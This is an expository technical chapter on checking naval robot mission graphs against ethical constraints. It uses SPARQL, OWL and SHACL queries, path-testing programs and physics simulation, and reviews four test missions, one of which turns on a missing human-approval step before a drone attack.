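A SPARQL query is a pattern of triples with blanks in it, and a query program returns every way of filling the blanks from the data. Words that begin with a question mark are the blanks. The Naval Postgraduate School's branch query lists each goal and what follows it. Without its columns for descriptions and mission phases, it looks like this:

```
SELECT ?goal ?nextOnSuccess ?nextOnFailure ?nextOnException
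WHERE {
  ?goal a meo:Goal .
  OPTIONAL { ?goal meo:hasNextOnSuccess ?nextOnSuccess . }
  OPTIONAL { ?goal meo:hasNextOnFailure ?nextOnFailure . }
  OPTIONAL { ?goal meo:hasNextOnException ?nextOnException . }
}
ORDER BY ?goal
```

Here "a" is short for isA, and "meo:" marks terms from the ontology. OPTIONAL keeps a goal in the answer even if it lacks that branch. Without it, the three final goals would disappear. The query returns this table for Sailor Overboard, with the descriptions shortened:

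| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | Goal2 | Goal7 | Goal8 | Launch |
| Goal2 | Goal4 | Goal3 | Goal5 | Go to best known position |
| Goal3 | Goal4 | Goal5 | Goal5 | Search for sailor |
| Goal4 | Goal5 | Goal5 | Goal5 | Track sailor until safe |
| Goal5 | Goal6 | Goal7 | Goal8 | Go to recovery point |
| Goal6 | | | | Halt: success |
| Goal7 | | | | Halt: failure |
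| Goal8 | | | | Halt: unexpected problem |

This query gives an officer a compact table to compare with the diagram they approved. It has no right or wrong answer, so the officer has to notice any mistake in the branches.

The initial-goal query finds the goal that a mission starts with, which is Goal1 here. According to a comment in the query, a mission should have only one initial goal, but the query does not enforce this. If a mission had two, the query would return two rows.

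The loop query finds goals that come after themselves. Its pattern is a single line with the same blank at both ends:

```
?loopingGoal meo:isFollowedBy ?loopingGoal .
```

### Why the loop query found no loops

The Naval Postgraduate School's loop query returns an empty table for Sailor Overboard, which is correct because no route in that mission returns to an earlier goal. But the build log shows the same empty table for all six missions, including Lifeboat Tracking, in which a robot repeats a cycle of tracking and reporting until another vessel relieves it. Later in the same log, a Python program that tries every sequence of outcomes reports infinite loops in Lifeboat Tracking. In one, the robot finds that no other vessel has relieved it and goes back to tracking the lifeboat.

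The query failed because ARQ was running without the reasoner it needs. The group knew this, since a comment in the query is a reminder to switch the reasoner on. Switching it on might still not be enough, because the mission files and the ontology use different names for the branches.

A query can find loops without a reasoner by following the branches itself:

```
?goal (meo:hasNextOnSuccess | meo:hasNextOnFailure |
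       meo:hasNextOnException)+ ?goal .
```

The vertical bars mean "or" and the plus sign means "one or more steps". With the branches in the log, this pattern matches 10 of the 18 goals in Lifeboat Tracking and none in Sailor Overboard. The matches may be acceptable, since the group now allows loops that have time-outs. A planner can use them to see where to look for a stopping condition. The group plans to check for this condition with a future query.

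An empty query result is reassuring only if the query would have found a problem had there been one. The simplest way to check is to run the query on a mission that contains a deliberate loop. Blais and Brutzman raised this concern in their March 2020 slides, where they warned that the worst error is one that nobody discovers and included a reminder to find out why ARQ was missing some problems.

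In the same slides, Blais and Brutzman describe searching the Sailor Overboard mission, with the reasoner on, for goals that have an end condition. They found none. If the ontology had contained a working rule that every goal has an end condition, the reasoner would have returned every goal, even though the mission names no particular end conditions. The rule was therefore missing or inactive, and they marked it for repair.

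### A missing sonar under the open-world assumption

Constraint5 of the search-and-sample mission requires the submarine to be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. Suppose that a planner gives the mission to a second submarine, Sub2, and lists only one piece of equipment:

```
Sub2 isA Vehicle
Sub2 hasFeature DepthGauge2
Constraint5 appliesTo SearchAndSample
SearchAndSample performableBy Sub2
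```

The planner may have forgotten to list the sonar, or Sub2 may not have one. To guard against this, the ontology's author adds a rule that every vehicle has a feature that can test Constraint5:

Vehicle ⊑ ∃hasFeature.(∃canTest.{Constraint5})

The reasoner then works as follows:

1. Sub2 is a vehicle, so it has some feature that can test Constraint5.
2. The orders do not name such a feature, but under the open-world assumption one may still exist.
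3. The reasoner infers that Sub2 has this feature, without identifying it.
4. A vehicle can recognise any constraint that one of its features can test, so Sub2 can recognise Constraint5.
5. None of this contradicts anything, so the reasoner reports no error.

The rule was meant to require a sonar, but it has added an imaginary one instead. In the 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues describe this as a general problem with OWL, because restrictions meant to limit the world sometimes add unknown things to it.

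A planner can force a contradiction by stating that the depth gauge is Sub2's only feature and that the gauge cannot test Constraint5. However, someone would have to write such statements for every vehicle and every constraint. If they forget one, the reasoner again reports no error.

SHACL is better suited to this job because it tests whether the data contain a required statement. A SHACL rule is called a shape. The following illustration covers the missing sonar, with "sh:" marking SHACL's own terms:

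```
:SurfaceVesselShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :Vehicle ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ( :hasFeature :canTest ) ;
    sh:hasValue :Constraint5 ;
    sh:message "No listed feature can test Constraint5."
  ] .
```

For each vehicle, a SHACL program follows hasFeature to the vehicle's equipment, then canTest to the constraints that the equipment can test, and checks that Constraint5 is among them. The first submarine, Sub1, passes because its sonar can test Constraint5. For Sub2, the program reports a violation and prints the message. The violation shows only that the orders do not mention a sonar for Sub2, which may still have one. The planner can then add the missing triple or choose another submarine.

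The order of the checks also matters. One of the OWL rules the group suggested implies that any vehicle able to perform a mission can recognise all the mission's constraints. If the reasoner applied that rule first, it would add the statement "Sub2 canIdentify Constraint5", and a shape that checked for this statement would pass. The shape above avoids the problem by checking equipment, but it is still safer to run such tests on the planner's own triples before the reasoner adds to them.

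SPARQL can also find missing statements, and one query can cover every constraint:

```
SELECT ?vehicle ?constraint
WHERE {
  ?vehicle a :Vehicle .
  ?constraint a :Constraint .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?vehicle :hasFeature/:canTest ?constraint . }
}
```

This avoids the "for all" that the group could not express in OWL. It searches for a constraint that a vehicle is not known to recognise, rather than proving that the vehicle can recognise every one. For Sub1 it returns Constraints 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, because the example's triples describe only what the sonar can test.

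Brutzman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were exploring SHACL as a way to get proofs like OWL's "without its peculiarities". That seems a good direction, though SHACL would work better alongside the reasoner than as a replacement for it. The reasoner inferred that the safety-equipment rule covers the journey home, and a basic SHACL test does not make such inferences.

Neither tool helps if the planner forgets Constraint5, because there is then no constraint to check the vehicle against. The Naval Postgraduate School's project page describes the published queries as "initial" and leaves it to future queries to check whether a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs. Such a query would need a list of required constraints from outside the mission. For example, the list might require human approval in every mission that includes an attack. Writing that list is a legal and moral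 task, and the ontology can only help to apply it.

### When two names mean one thing

Blais and Brutzman suggested that a rule allowing only one first goal might be better than a query, because the reasoner would report a contradiction if a mission had two distinct ones. However, OWL does not assume that different names refer to different things.

Suppose a planner mistakenly adds "SearchAndSample startsWith Goal5" to a mission that already starts with Goal1. The reasoner then treats the search of Area A (Goal1) and the journey home (Goal5) as the same goal. This breaks no rule in version 3.0 of the ontology, so no error appears.

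The mistake may then show up as a loop. Goal4 comes after Goal1 in the mission graph, and Goal5 comes after Goal4, so if Goal5 is the same goal as Goal1, then Goal1 comes after itself. A loop query with a working reasoner would report this even though no branch is wrong, and the planner could waste a lot of time looking for a faulty branch.

OWL has a statement that declares that all the names in a list refer to different things. With this statement, a mission with two first goals causes a contradiction. A converter could add the statement to every mission automatically, because XML already requires each goal in a file to have its own identifier.

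SHACL has the opposite weakness, because it counts different names as different things. Suppose that two officers must approve an attack, and the orders list OfficerA and WeaponsOfficer as approvers. An OWL reasoner cannot infer that two people approved it, because both names may belong to one person. The orders would pass a SHACL shape that requires at least two approvers, even if OfficerA is the weapons officer. In that case, declaring the names different would not help, because the declaration would be false. The orders need a single official identifier for each person.

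### An approval step that no route reaches

The hospital-ship mission contains a more serious error that a simple logical check could have found. In its scenario, an opponent plants transmitters on a friendly hospital ship so that its signals look like a threat. The group wrote one version in which the drones respond at once and another with "ethical control", in which they first identify the source and ask a human commander. The Naval Postgraduate School's branch query gives this answer for the main goals of the second version:

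| Goal | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 23: Receive threat signals | 24 | 24 |
| 24: Move to threat | 27 | 27 |
| 25: Identify friend or foe | 26 | 26 |
| 26: Ask human commander | 27 | 36 |
| 27: Attack | End | End |
| 36: Attack denied | 37 | 37 |

Goal 24 leads straight to the attack, and no goal leads to Goal 25, the step that was supposed to make this version ethical. If the drones followed this file, they would attack without identifying the ship or asking anyone. Somebody probably typed 27 instead of 25.

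Another clue is in the build log, where the program that tries every sequence of outcomes reports 93 paths for each version. The totals match because the drones can reach the same chain of goals in both. The mission file dates from February 2020, and the faulty branch still appears in the log, which lists query software built in September 2021. The group may have corrected it since.

The file is valid XML with one first goal and no loops. The statements are also consistent, since skipping an approval does not contradict any of them. The branch query showed the mistake, but only as one row in a table of ten goals.

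The group's 2018 rules for mission graphs already forbid goals that no route can reach. A query could enforce this rule by following every branch from the first goal and listing any goals it doesn't reach. In this mission, it would return Goals 25, 26, 36 and 37.

The check would also return unreachable goals in two other missions. No branch leads to the three low-fuel goals in Lifeboat Tracking, or to three similar ones in the pirate mission. An alarm outside the graph may be meant to trigger these. The pirate mission has another unreachable goal, in which the robot checks for guidance during an attack and humans can override it.

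Every route to the attack must pass through a successful approval. Checking that the drones can reach the approval goal is not enough, because another route might bypass it. A program can test this ethical requirement using only the branches already in the file. It deletes the success branch of Goal 26 and checks whether the drones can still reach Goal 27. In the published file they can, so the test fails. It would pass if Goal 24 led to Goal 25 instead.

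### What a passed check proves

The claim by Brutzman and colleagues in 2022 that the ontology can rule out any breach of a constraint goes too far, because the model leaves out the conditions for success, failure and breach. A weaker theorem does hold. Suppose that two conditions are met:

1. The robot runs the same mission graph that the commander approved.
2. Every goal ends and correctly reports its outcome.

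If conditions 1 and 2 hold, the robot always moves to the goal that the commander approved for the outcome that occurred. The robot starts at the approved first goal. Whenever it is at an approved goal and an outcome occurs, it reports that outcome (condition 2), and the graph sends it to the approved next goal (condition 1). The same argument applies at every step until the mission ends.

If only condition 1 holds, the robot still cannot leave the mission graph. A robot on the Sailor Overboard mission has no attack goal to move to, whatever its sensors report. This guarantee is useful and much easier to give for a mission graph than for a system that generates its own plans. But the robot may take a branch meant for other circumstances. If Goal2 reports success when the sailor is not at the expected position, the robot skips the search in Goal3 and starts tracking a position where there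 is no sailor.

Condition 1 is not automatically met either, because the robot's graph may differ from the approved one wherever the converter substitutes a failure branch. A commander who reviews the converted branches in the branch query's output approves something closer to what the robot will run.

The 2022 paper also claims that the ontology can verify that at least some executions might achieve the mission's goals. This claim is easier to defend because it requires only one route to a successful ending, such as the route through Goals 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 in Sailor Overboard.

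To prove that no constraint is broken, we must also assume that the robot reports a coming breach early enough to avoid it and that the next goal actually avoids it. These two assumptions already contain most of what we want to prove, and tests are needed to find out whether a real robot satisfies them.

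## Checking constraints in simulated missions

Simulation is a safe way to start testing, because a simulated submarine that enters a forbidden area harms nobody. The naval group's simulations range from a person typing replies at a keyboard to a detailed model of a submarine moving through water. How much each one can show depends on who or what decides that a constraint is about to be broken.

| Simulation | What goes in | Who decides that a breach is coming | What comes out |
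|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal by hand | The mission graph | A person at a keyboard | The order of goals and the ending |
| Trial of every path | The mission graph | Nobody, since a program tries all three replies at each goal | The number of paths, and any loops |
| Physics-based simulation | The mission, a model of the vehicle, zones and sea conditions | The vehicle's software | The vehicle's track, instrument readings and the outcome of each goal |

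Rehearsals and path trials test only the mission graph. Ships, zones and distances come in only with physics-based simulation.

### Rehearsing the mission graph by hand

In a rehearsal, a person stands in for the submarine. The program prints a command, such as "Search Area A", and the person types whether the goal succeeded, failed or ended with a constraint. The program looks up the next goal and prints its command. The group's 14-line Prolog engine is enough for this. The 2018 paper prints two rehearsals:

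| Command | Reply in one run | Reply in another run |
|---|---|---|
| Search Area A | Succeed | Constraint |
| Take a sample from Area A | Succeed | (skipped) |
| Search Area B | Succeed | (skipped) |
| Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Succeed | Constraint |
| Return to base | Succeed | Constraint |
| **Ending** | **Mission complete** | **Mission abort** |

The person running the rehearsal can type "constraint" without a reason. A rehearsal can show whether the orders lead to a sensible response if the submarine reports that it is about to breach a constraint. It can't show whether the submarine would notice a ship in time, because the program has no map, sonar or clock.

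Even that depends on the person having a cause in mind. Someone who isn't thinking of a case like the broken beacon may see three constraints and an abort as a reasonable precaution. Planners could make rehearsals more useful by writing a cause beside each reply and keeping that cause in effect for as long as it would last.

The group also rehearsed the mission in the combat simulator COMBATXXI, with a person again supplying the replies. The results corresponded to those from Prolog. This is decent evidence that different programs can run the same orders the same way, but it is no evidence of how a submarine would behave.

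A language model can also take the person's place. In December 2020, the programmer Jon Cefalu connected the group's pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The Naval Postgraduate School's project page describes the game's responses as interesting and "occasionally outlandish". A current model would probably invent more plausible situations, which could help planners think of cases they had missed. But it would still be making up the ships' positions, so its reply of "constraint" would have no better basis than a person's.

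### Counting the paths

A careful planner will want to try every possible sequence of replies, and the number of sequences is easy to work out by starting from the last goal. With only success and failure, the journey home (Goal 5) can end in two ways. The rendezvous (Goal 4) leads to Goal 5 after either reply, so there are 2 + 2 = 4 paths from there. The same method works for the other goals and for three outcomes:

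| Starting from | Paths with two outcomes | Paths with three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 5: return | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Goal 4: rendezvous | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Goal 3: search B | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| Goal 2: sample A | 8 + 2 = 10 | 27 + 3 + 9 = 39 |
| Goal 1: search A | 10 + 8 = 18 | 39 + 27 + 9 = 75 |

The third column assumes that a constraint outcome in Goal 2 or Goal 3 leads to the rendezvous, as it does in Goal 1. If both led straight home, the total would be 57.

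At a minute per path, a person could try all 75 in an hour and a quarter. Larger missions soon become impractical. The count grows fastest when every goal leads to the next one whatever its outcome:

| Goals | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |

If a mission has 10 goals with three possible outcomes each, a person working without a break would need 41 days to check every path. With 20 goals, a program that checked 1,000 paths a second would need about 40 days.

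Fortunately, planners rarely need every path. The next goal depends only on the current goal and the reply, so the example mission has just 15 branches to get right, three for each goal. Six well-chosen runs cover all of them:

| Run | Replies, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Succeed, succeed, succeed, succeed, succeed |
| 2 | Fail, fail, fail, fail |
| 3 | Fail, constraint, constraint, constraint |
| 4 | Succeed, fail, succeed |
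| 5 | Succeed, constraint, succeed, succeed |
| 6 | Constraint, succeed, succeed |

A mission with 20 goals has at most 60 branches, which an officer could check in an afternoon. Neither this check nor queries for loops and unreachable goals require a list of paths. Complete paths are mainly useful for showing a person a whole mission from start to finish, and a few dozen are enough for that.

### A program that tries every path

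In their August 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues had a simple Lisp routine that showed how to run every sequence for one mission, and they listed automatic testing of all missions as future work. Cefalu demonstrated a Python program for this four months later. It reads a mission's AVCL file and supplies the replies itself:

1. At each goal, it replies "success" unless it has already tried everything that follows from that reply. It then tries "failure", and finally "exception" (the constraint outcome).
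2. If a goal comes up twice on one path, it records a loop and replies "exception" until the mission ends.
3. When the mission ends, it adds one to its count of paths and starts again with the next untried sequence.

Step 2 has a weakness, noted in a comment in the Naval Postgraduate School's source code. If the exception branches themselves form a loop, the program runs forever.

Ending a path at the first repeated goal loses little, since a second pass through the loop offers the same choices as the first. But the program can't determine whether a loop is dangerous, because the graph doesn't include the time-out that would stop a real robot. A loop with a sensible time limit therefore produces the same message as one without.

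The program can also warn when an order has no failure branch, in which case it treats a failure as a success. The warning includes the example of an order to turn off circuit breakers. If that order fails and the mission continues as though it had succeeded, the next order could send a worker to repair a live wire. The warning is useful, but it appears only when the user requests validation, and the command that tests the group's whole library of missions runs without it.

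### What the automatic test missed

According to a build log from the Naval Postgraduate School, the program "succeeded in exhaustively testing" five of the group's six missions, but the program's path counts show that the tests were not exhaustive. The build, including file conversion and queries, took 43 seconds.

Counting back through its branches, the mission to rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard has 3 paths from Goal 5, 9 from Goal 4, 15 from Goal 3 and 27 from Goal 2. The launch, Goal 1, leads to Goal 2 if it succeeds and to a final state if it fails or meets an unexpected problem, so there are 27 + 1 + 1 = 29 paths. The program also prompts for a reply in the final state, which triples every count, so the total should be 87 paths, but the log shows 81.

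The missing six are the paths on which the launch does not succeed. The cause is a small mistake in the code:

1. The program tries every path that begins with a successful first goal.
2. It then backs up to the start of the mission to look for untried replies.
3. It treats being back at the start as proof that it has finished, although it has not yet tried "failure" or "exception" for the first goal.

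This hardly matters in the sailor mission, because both missing branches lead directly to a halt. In the search-and-sample mission, however, the program would try only the 39 paths on which the search of Area A succeeds and skip the other 36, including the one where a broken beacon leaves the submarine stranded. To fix this, the program only has to check that it has finished all three replies to the first goal before it stops.

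The sixth mission, about pirates, has too many paths for the program to finish. According to its help text, a large mission could take "days, years, or decades", so users can set a limit. Cefalu set this limit to 2,000 paths per mission in *Mission Execution Engine implementation in python, which takes AVCL files as input*. In the log, the pirate test stopped at this limit, with loops on 385 of the 2,000 paths.

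The 2,000 paths are a narrow sample because the program always tries success first and changes the latest replies before the earlier ones. The last loop it reported still begins with 24 successes, so all 2,000 paths must begin that way. The test therefore never tried a failure or a constraint outcome in the first 24 steps. If time is short, it would be much better to cover every branch once and then choose further paths at random.

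"Succeeded" in the log also means only that the program stopped by itself. The five successes include a mission with infinite loops and the hospital-ship mission with its unreachable approval step. The program tried its paths through the hospital-ship mission without reporting a problem because it had no rule that an attack requires approval. A comment in the source code lists a check for unreachable goals as "highly recommended" future work.

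### Search procedures that contain loops

The group also rehearsed Goal 1's cell-by-cell search by hand. In one run, the person replied that the submarine had moved forward, found no target, met an obstacle, backed up, moved into another cell and found the target there. The program then reported success for Goal 1.

According to the 2018 paper, the group's rehearsals cover every branch of the search procedure. No computer could simulate every possible seabed, however. Area A measures 500 metres by 3,000, so a grid of 100-metre squares would have 150 cells. If each cell is either open or blocked, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible maps, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵.

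A short argument is still enough to prove that the search ends. The submarine treats any cell it has backed out of as an obstacle, so it enters each cell at most once and backs out of it at most once. There are 149 cells besides the starting cell, so it makes at most 298 moves. Each move takes 50 seconds at 2 metres per second, so on any map the search ends within 14,900 seconds, or a little over four hours.

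However, this holds only if the software follows the procedure. A programming error that erased the submarine's record of an obstacle could send it around the same four cells until its battery ran down. The group's time-out would end such a search and report a failure.

Every search that exceeds the time limit follows the failure branch, so planners don't have to foresee each cause of delay. They do have to choose a sensible limit, because a two-hour limit would cut off some searches that were working properly but needed four hours. The failure branch also has to suit the likely causes of delay. If a strong current slowed the search of Area A, the submarine will probably also run out of time in Area B, its next goal.

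A time-out does not ensure that a mission meets its constraints, because a robot can finish a search early and report success even though it passed too close to a ship. Physics-based simulation is the way to test whether the software would detect the ship in time.

### Physics-based simulation in AUV Workbench

AUV Workbench grew out of the difficulty of testing a submarine's mission software in a tank. The group could test its first submarine, Phoenix, in a tank because thrusters across its body let it manoeuvre in a tight space. The second, Aries, lacked these thrusters, so the group could not test its mission software extensively in the tank and used a detailed model of the vehicle and its surroundings instead.

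The model has six degrees of freedom. A submarine can move forward or back, left or right, and up or down. It can also roll from side to side, pitch its nose up or down, and turn left or right. A simulator of this type usually repeats four steps:

1. The vehicle's software compares its position with its planned route and sets the rudder, fins and propellers.
2. The physics model works out the forces on the hull and the acceleration they cause.
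3. It uses the acceleration to update the vehicle's speed, and the speed to update its position.
4. A checking program compares the new position with the zones and other limits.

*AUV Workbench Mission Report* (Brutzman, 2012) documents a run of a mission similar to the standard example. The submarine had to search one area, take a sample in a second, search a third and meet another vehicle in a fourth. The input also included launch and recovery points, a duration of 3,000 seconds for each goal, and a rectangular area to avoid between the launch point and the first search. The recorded conditions were ideal, with no waves, wind, current or navigation error.

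The run produced a series of images of the submarine's track and 13 charts of readings such as depth, speed, rudder angle and battery power. After the rendezvous failed, the submarine travelled to the recovery point and completed the mission. The run therefore tested a failure branch under realistic motion, which a rehearsal by hand can't do.

Brutzman's simulated mission is weaker as a test of constraints. It gives each goal a branch for success and one for failure, but none for a constraint. The software treated the avoid area as an obstacle to plan a route around. The report also gives no figure for how close the submarine came to that area, so readers have to judge the distance from the images. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues still listed support for version 3 of AVCL as a planned improvement to AUV Workbench, and suggested converting missions back to version 2 in the meantime. Version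 2.1 has no constraint branch, so a converted mission would lose the branch that the group had added for ethical limits.

A better test would keep the vehicle's judgement separate from the tester's. The vehicle's software has to decide from simulated sensors whether a breach is coming, as it would at sea. The simulator also holds the true positions of the submarine and every ship, so a second program can mark the answer:

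| | Software reports a constraint | Software does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A breach was coming** | Correct warning | Missed breach |
| **No breach was coming** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Identifying false alarms is one of the few respects in which a simulated test is more informative than a real one. At sea, the submarine turns away after a warning, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A simulator can go back to the moment of the warning, switch off the constraint exit and let the submarine carry on. If the submarine then passes the ship at 3,000 metres, the warning was a false alarm.

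### How a coarse time step can hide a breach

The check in step 4 is simple geometry. The submarine is inside a rectangular zone if its position lies between the left and right edges and between the top and bottom edges. It is inside a circular zone if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. The shipping-lane rule also requires the depth.

But the program makes this check only at certain moments. Suppose that a submarine travels at 2 metres per second towards a forbidden strip that begins 140 metres ahead and is 20 metres wide. It enters the strip after 70 seconds and leaves after 80. The 2012 run lists a sample interval of 17 seconds. A simulator may well calculate motion in finer steps than it records, but a program that checked the zone only every 17 seconds would find this:

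| Time | Distance travelled | In the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| 51 s | 102 m | No |
| 68 s | 136 m | No |
| 85 s | 170 m | No |

The submarine spent ten seconds in the zone, but the test recorded no breach. With a different starting point, one of the checks might have caught it. On average, checks 17 seconds apart miss a ten-second breach about 41% of the time, while checks one second apart would always catch it.

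Instead of using a shorter step, the program can catch breaches between checks by testing whether the line from one position to the next crosses the zone. This test is exact if the submarine moves in a straight line. The program can also widen the zone by adding a 17-metre border. No moment is more than 8.5 seconds from a check, and the submarine travels at most 17 metres in that time, so every breach will trigger at least one check. But the program will also raise a false alarm whenever the submarine passes legally through the border.

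This problem is much smaller for large circular zones than for narrow strips. Suppose that a ship and the submarine move past each other at a relative speed of 12 metres per second and come within 995 metres, which breaks the 1,000-metre rule by 5 metres. The breach lasts 2 × √(1,000² − 995²) ÷ 12 ≈ 16.6 seconds, so checks every 17 seconds could miss it. A deeper breach would last longer, and the checks would detect it. The error is therefore at most about 5 metres, which is unlikely to matter.

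The delay before a warning matters more. In the earlier example, a submarine with a top speed of 2 metres per second could just keep 1,000 metres from an approaching ship if it moved off as soon as the ship came within 5,000 metres. If the next check comes 17 seconds later, the ship has covered 170 metres, and the closest distance falls to 4,830 × 2/10 = 966 metres. The test therefore shows a breach that would not happen at sea if the real vehicle checks more often than the simulated one, and misses a real breach if the real vehicle checks less often.

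A coarse time step can also put the submarine in the wrong place. If the submarine were turning in a circle with a radius of 40 metres, again at 2 metres per second, a simulator that moved it straight ahead for 17 seconds before updating its heading would place it about 14 metres from its true position. With one-second steps, the error would be less than a metre. A simple check for such problems is to repeat the run with a step half as long and see whether the result changes.

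### Searching for breaches automatically

A single run tests one set of conditions, and planners tend to choose conditions they have already thought about. Falsification instead uses a program to vary the conditions and look for a combination that breaks a constraint.

The program needs a score that shows how close each run came to a breach. For the 1,000-metre rule, the score can be the closest distance to any ship minus 1,000 metres. Take a submarine with a top speed of 4 metres per second that detects ships at 5,000 metres and moves off at once by the best route:

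| Ship's speed | Closest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2,000 m | +1,000 m |
| 15 m/s | 1,333 m | +333 m |
| 20 m/s | 1,000 m | 0 m |
| 22 m/s | 909 m | −91 m |

The first two runs both pass, so a test that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would not show whether the program should try faster or slower ships next. The scores show that faster ships are more dangerous, and the program finds a breach at 22 metres per second, about 43 knots. Few ships are that fast, so a commander might accept the risk.

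The search is more useful when it varies several conditions at once. If poor water conditions reduce the detection range to 4,000 metres, a ship at 16 metres per second, or 31 knots, is enough to reduce the closest distance to exactly 1,000 metres. A planner who tested fast ships and poor sonar separately could easily miss this combination. In practice, the program would run the full simulator each time instead of using a formula. It could also vary the current, the ship's course and the time when an instrument fails.

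The score has to come from the true positions, since a submarine that fails to detect a ship also fails to record how close it came. It should also include the closest distance reached between time steps, or the search will miss the same brief breaches that the checks miss.

In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues called for tests designed to make a vehicle break its constraints, and the Naval Postgraduate School's project page lists "massive testing" in realistic virtual environments as a next step. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing and evaluation, also includes adversarial testing among its methods, along with continuous testing and checks while the system runs.

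When a search finds a breach, a person still has to decide what is at fault and how to fix it. In the example above, the planner could shorten the mission, choose a faster submarine, require better sonar or accept a smaller standoff. After each change, the program can rerun the simulation with the same ship at the same speed to check whether the breach still occurs.

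## Four naval test missions and their results

From March 2019 to March 2020, the Naval Postgraduate School and Raytheon applied the whole procedure to four naval missions. Raytheon's missile division paid for the work, and one of its engineers co-wrote the 2020 report on it. Brutzman and colleagues chose scenarios that they could publish as stand-ins for classified ones. In order of difficulty, the robot helps rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracks a distant lifeboat, defends a merchant ship against pirates, and responds to a false warship signal from a hospital ship.

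Brutzman and colleagues describe each mission as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed to explain success in combat. Orienting includes applying the rules of engagement and identifying every contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. They consider the simpler sense-decide-act cycle of classical robotics inadequate for a robot that can use lethal force.

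### Sailor overboard

The robot launches, goes to the sailor's best known position, tracks the sailor until the rescue is complete and returns. The ship is close enough for its crew to take manual control, so the mission has no formal approval step. The crew can order the robot to stand off if it gets in the way, and can talk to the sailor through its loudspeaker.

The main constraint is to avoid interfering with the rescue. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) puts this constraint beside the tracking goal but gives no distance, so the robot has no condition to test. That may be acceptable while the crew is watching.

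Brutzman and colleagues found that a mission diagram is easiest to follow when time runs from left to right and the goals are grouped into phases. Comparing the two versions of the diagram supports this. The August 2019 version mixes goals with notes and does not specify whether a person decides on the launch. The November version has eight numbered goals and makes the launch an immediate response to the alarm.

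### Lifeboat tracking

The lifeboat is over the horizon, where radio contact may fail, so the commander has to decide in advance what the robot should do without new orders. The robot travels to the search area, finds the lifeboat, reports its position and marks it with a beacon. It then stays close and sends periodic reports until another vessel relieves it. People monitor the reports and coordinate the rescue, and the robot can ask them for guidance. Brutzman and colleagues also thought a different ship could take over supervision partway through.

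The constraints include low fuel and time limits. A robot that runs low on fuel can land on the lifeboat, attach itself to the boat or drift nearby, and keep its beacon on while it has power. This sensibly puts the people in the lifeboat ahead of recovering the robot. However, a drone that lands on a crowded boat could injure someone, and the diagram does not specify how to choose among the three options.

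Brutzman and colleagues concluded that several constraints can apply at once but need careful thought. For example, the diagram appears to give low fuel its own exit, separate from the one for lost radio contact, but a goal in the AVCL file has only one exit for all its constraints. This is probably why no branch in the file leads to the low-fuel goals.

The diagram also shows that the conversion program fills in missing failure branches by design, because Brutzman and McGhee's legend gives the same rule. A commander who reads the diagram and an engineer who reads AVCL's documentation would still expect different behavior from the same orders.

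In the mission's simplest loop, the robot fails to find the lifeboat, returns to the search area and tries again. The Naval Postgraduate School's automatic test tried 1,363 paths and found loops in 49. Brutzman and McGhee say human orders or preset limits will end each loop, but the diagram gives no values for the limits.

### Pirate boats

In the third mission, a robot overtakes a gang of pirates in small boats trying to seize a merchant ship. It finds and tracks the ship, identifies the boats around it, warns the pirates, and attacks if they attack. Its constraints include low fuel, low ammunition and the need for authority to use lethal force.

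The robot passes within range of the pirates' guns to photograph the boats and identify them. It can take this risk without endangering a crew, which fits Arkin's point that robots need not shoot first.

The diagrams include six points at which the robot checks its authority or consults people:

| Goal | What the robot needs to know |
|---|---|
| 31 | Does it have the authority its mission requires? |
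| 32.3 | Do people agree with its identification of each vessel? |
| 33 | Should it begin warnings, which may provoke the pirates? |
| 36 | Should it escalate the warnings? |
| 42 | If ammunition is low, should it disengage or fight on? |
| 43 | Should it keep attacking or return to tracking? |

Brutzman and colleagues found that grouping goals into phases keeps a large mission manageable. They also found that loops were necessary, and that human checkpoints help keep the robot from getting stuck.

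But one of the checkpoints, Goal 31, has no failure branch. The Naval Postgraduate School's build log shows that the conversion program added one that leads to the next goal, so a robot that fails to confirm its authority still starts identifying vessels. People can still stop it at Goals 32.3 and 33, which have their own failure branches.

The approval can also come long before the shooting. After Goal 33, the robot warns the pirates and watches them. If they do not retreat and the answer to "Pirates attack?" is yes, it moves to the counterattack. The diagram notes that lethal force "is authorized" at this point but has no separate goal for obtaining that authorization. Brutzman and colleagues allow people to approve lethal force either at the time or beforehand, in which case the robot stores the approval in its memory. A stored approval works without radio contact but can go out of date.

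The file differs from the diagram once the attack has begun. The last goal of the attack sequence leads to Goal 36, bypassing Goal 43, where people can interrupt the attack. The last goal of the warning sequence also leads to Goal 36, so someone may have copied the branch. As a result, in one path of the automatic test, the robot attacks the pirates, asks whether it should escalate its warnings, fires a warning shot and then goes back to confirm its authority.

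People could still intervene at Goal 36, but an officer who answers "no" to more warnings may not know whether that answer also stops the attack.

### The hospital ship and the false warship signal

The last mission adds an opponent who tries to trick a swarm of armed drones into attacking a hospital ship on their own side. In Brutzman and McGhee's diagram, the opponent studies the ship in harbour, boards it secretly and attaches transmitters that imitate a threat. The opponent then withdraws, switches them on, watches the reaction and escapes.

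Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders for the drones:

| Step | Immediate reaction | Identification and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Detect a signal above a set strength | Detect a signal above a set strength |
| Orient | Move to the source | Move to the source and identify the contact |
| Decide | No decision | Ask a human commander |
| Act | Attack | Attack if the commander agrees, otherwise fall back and search for intruders |
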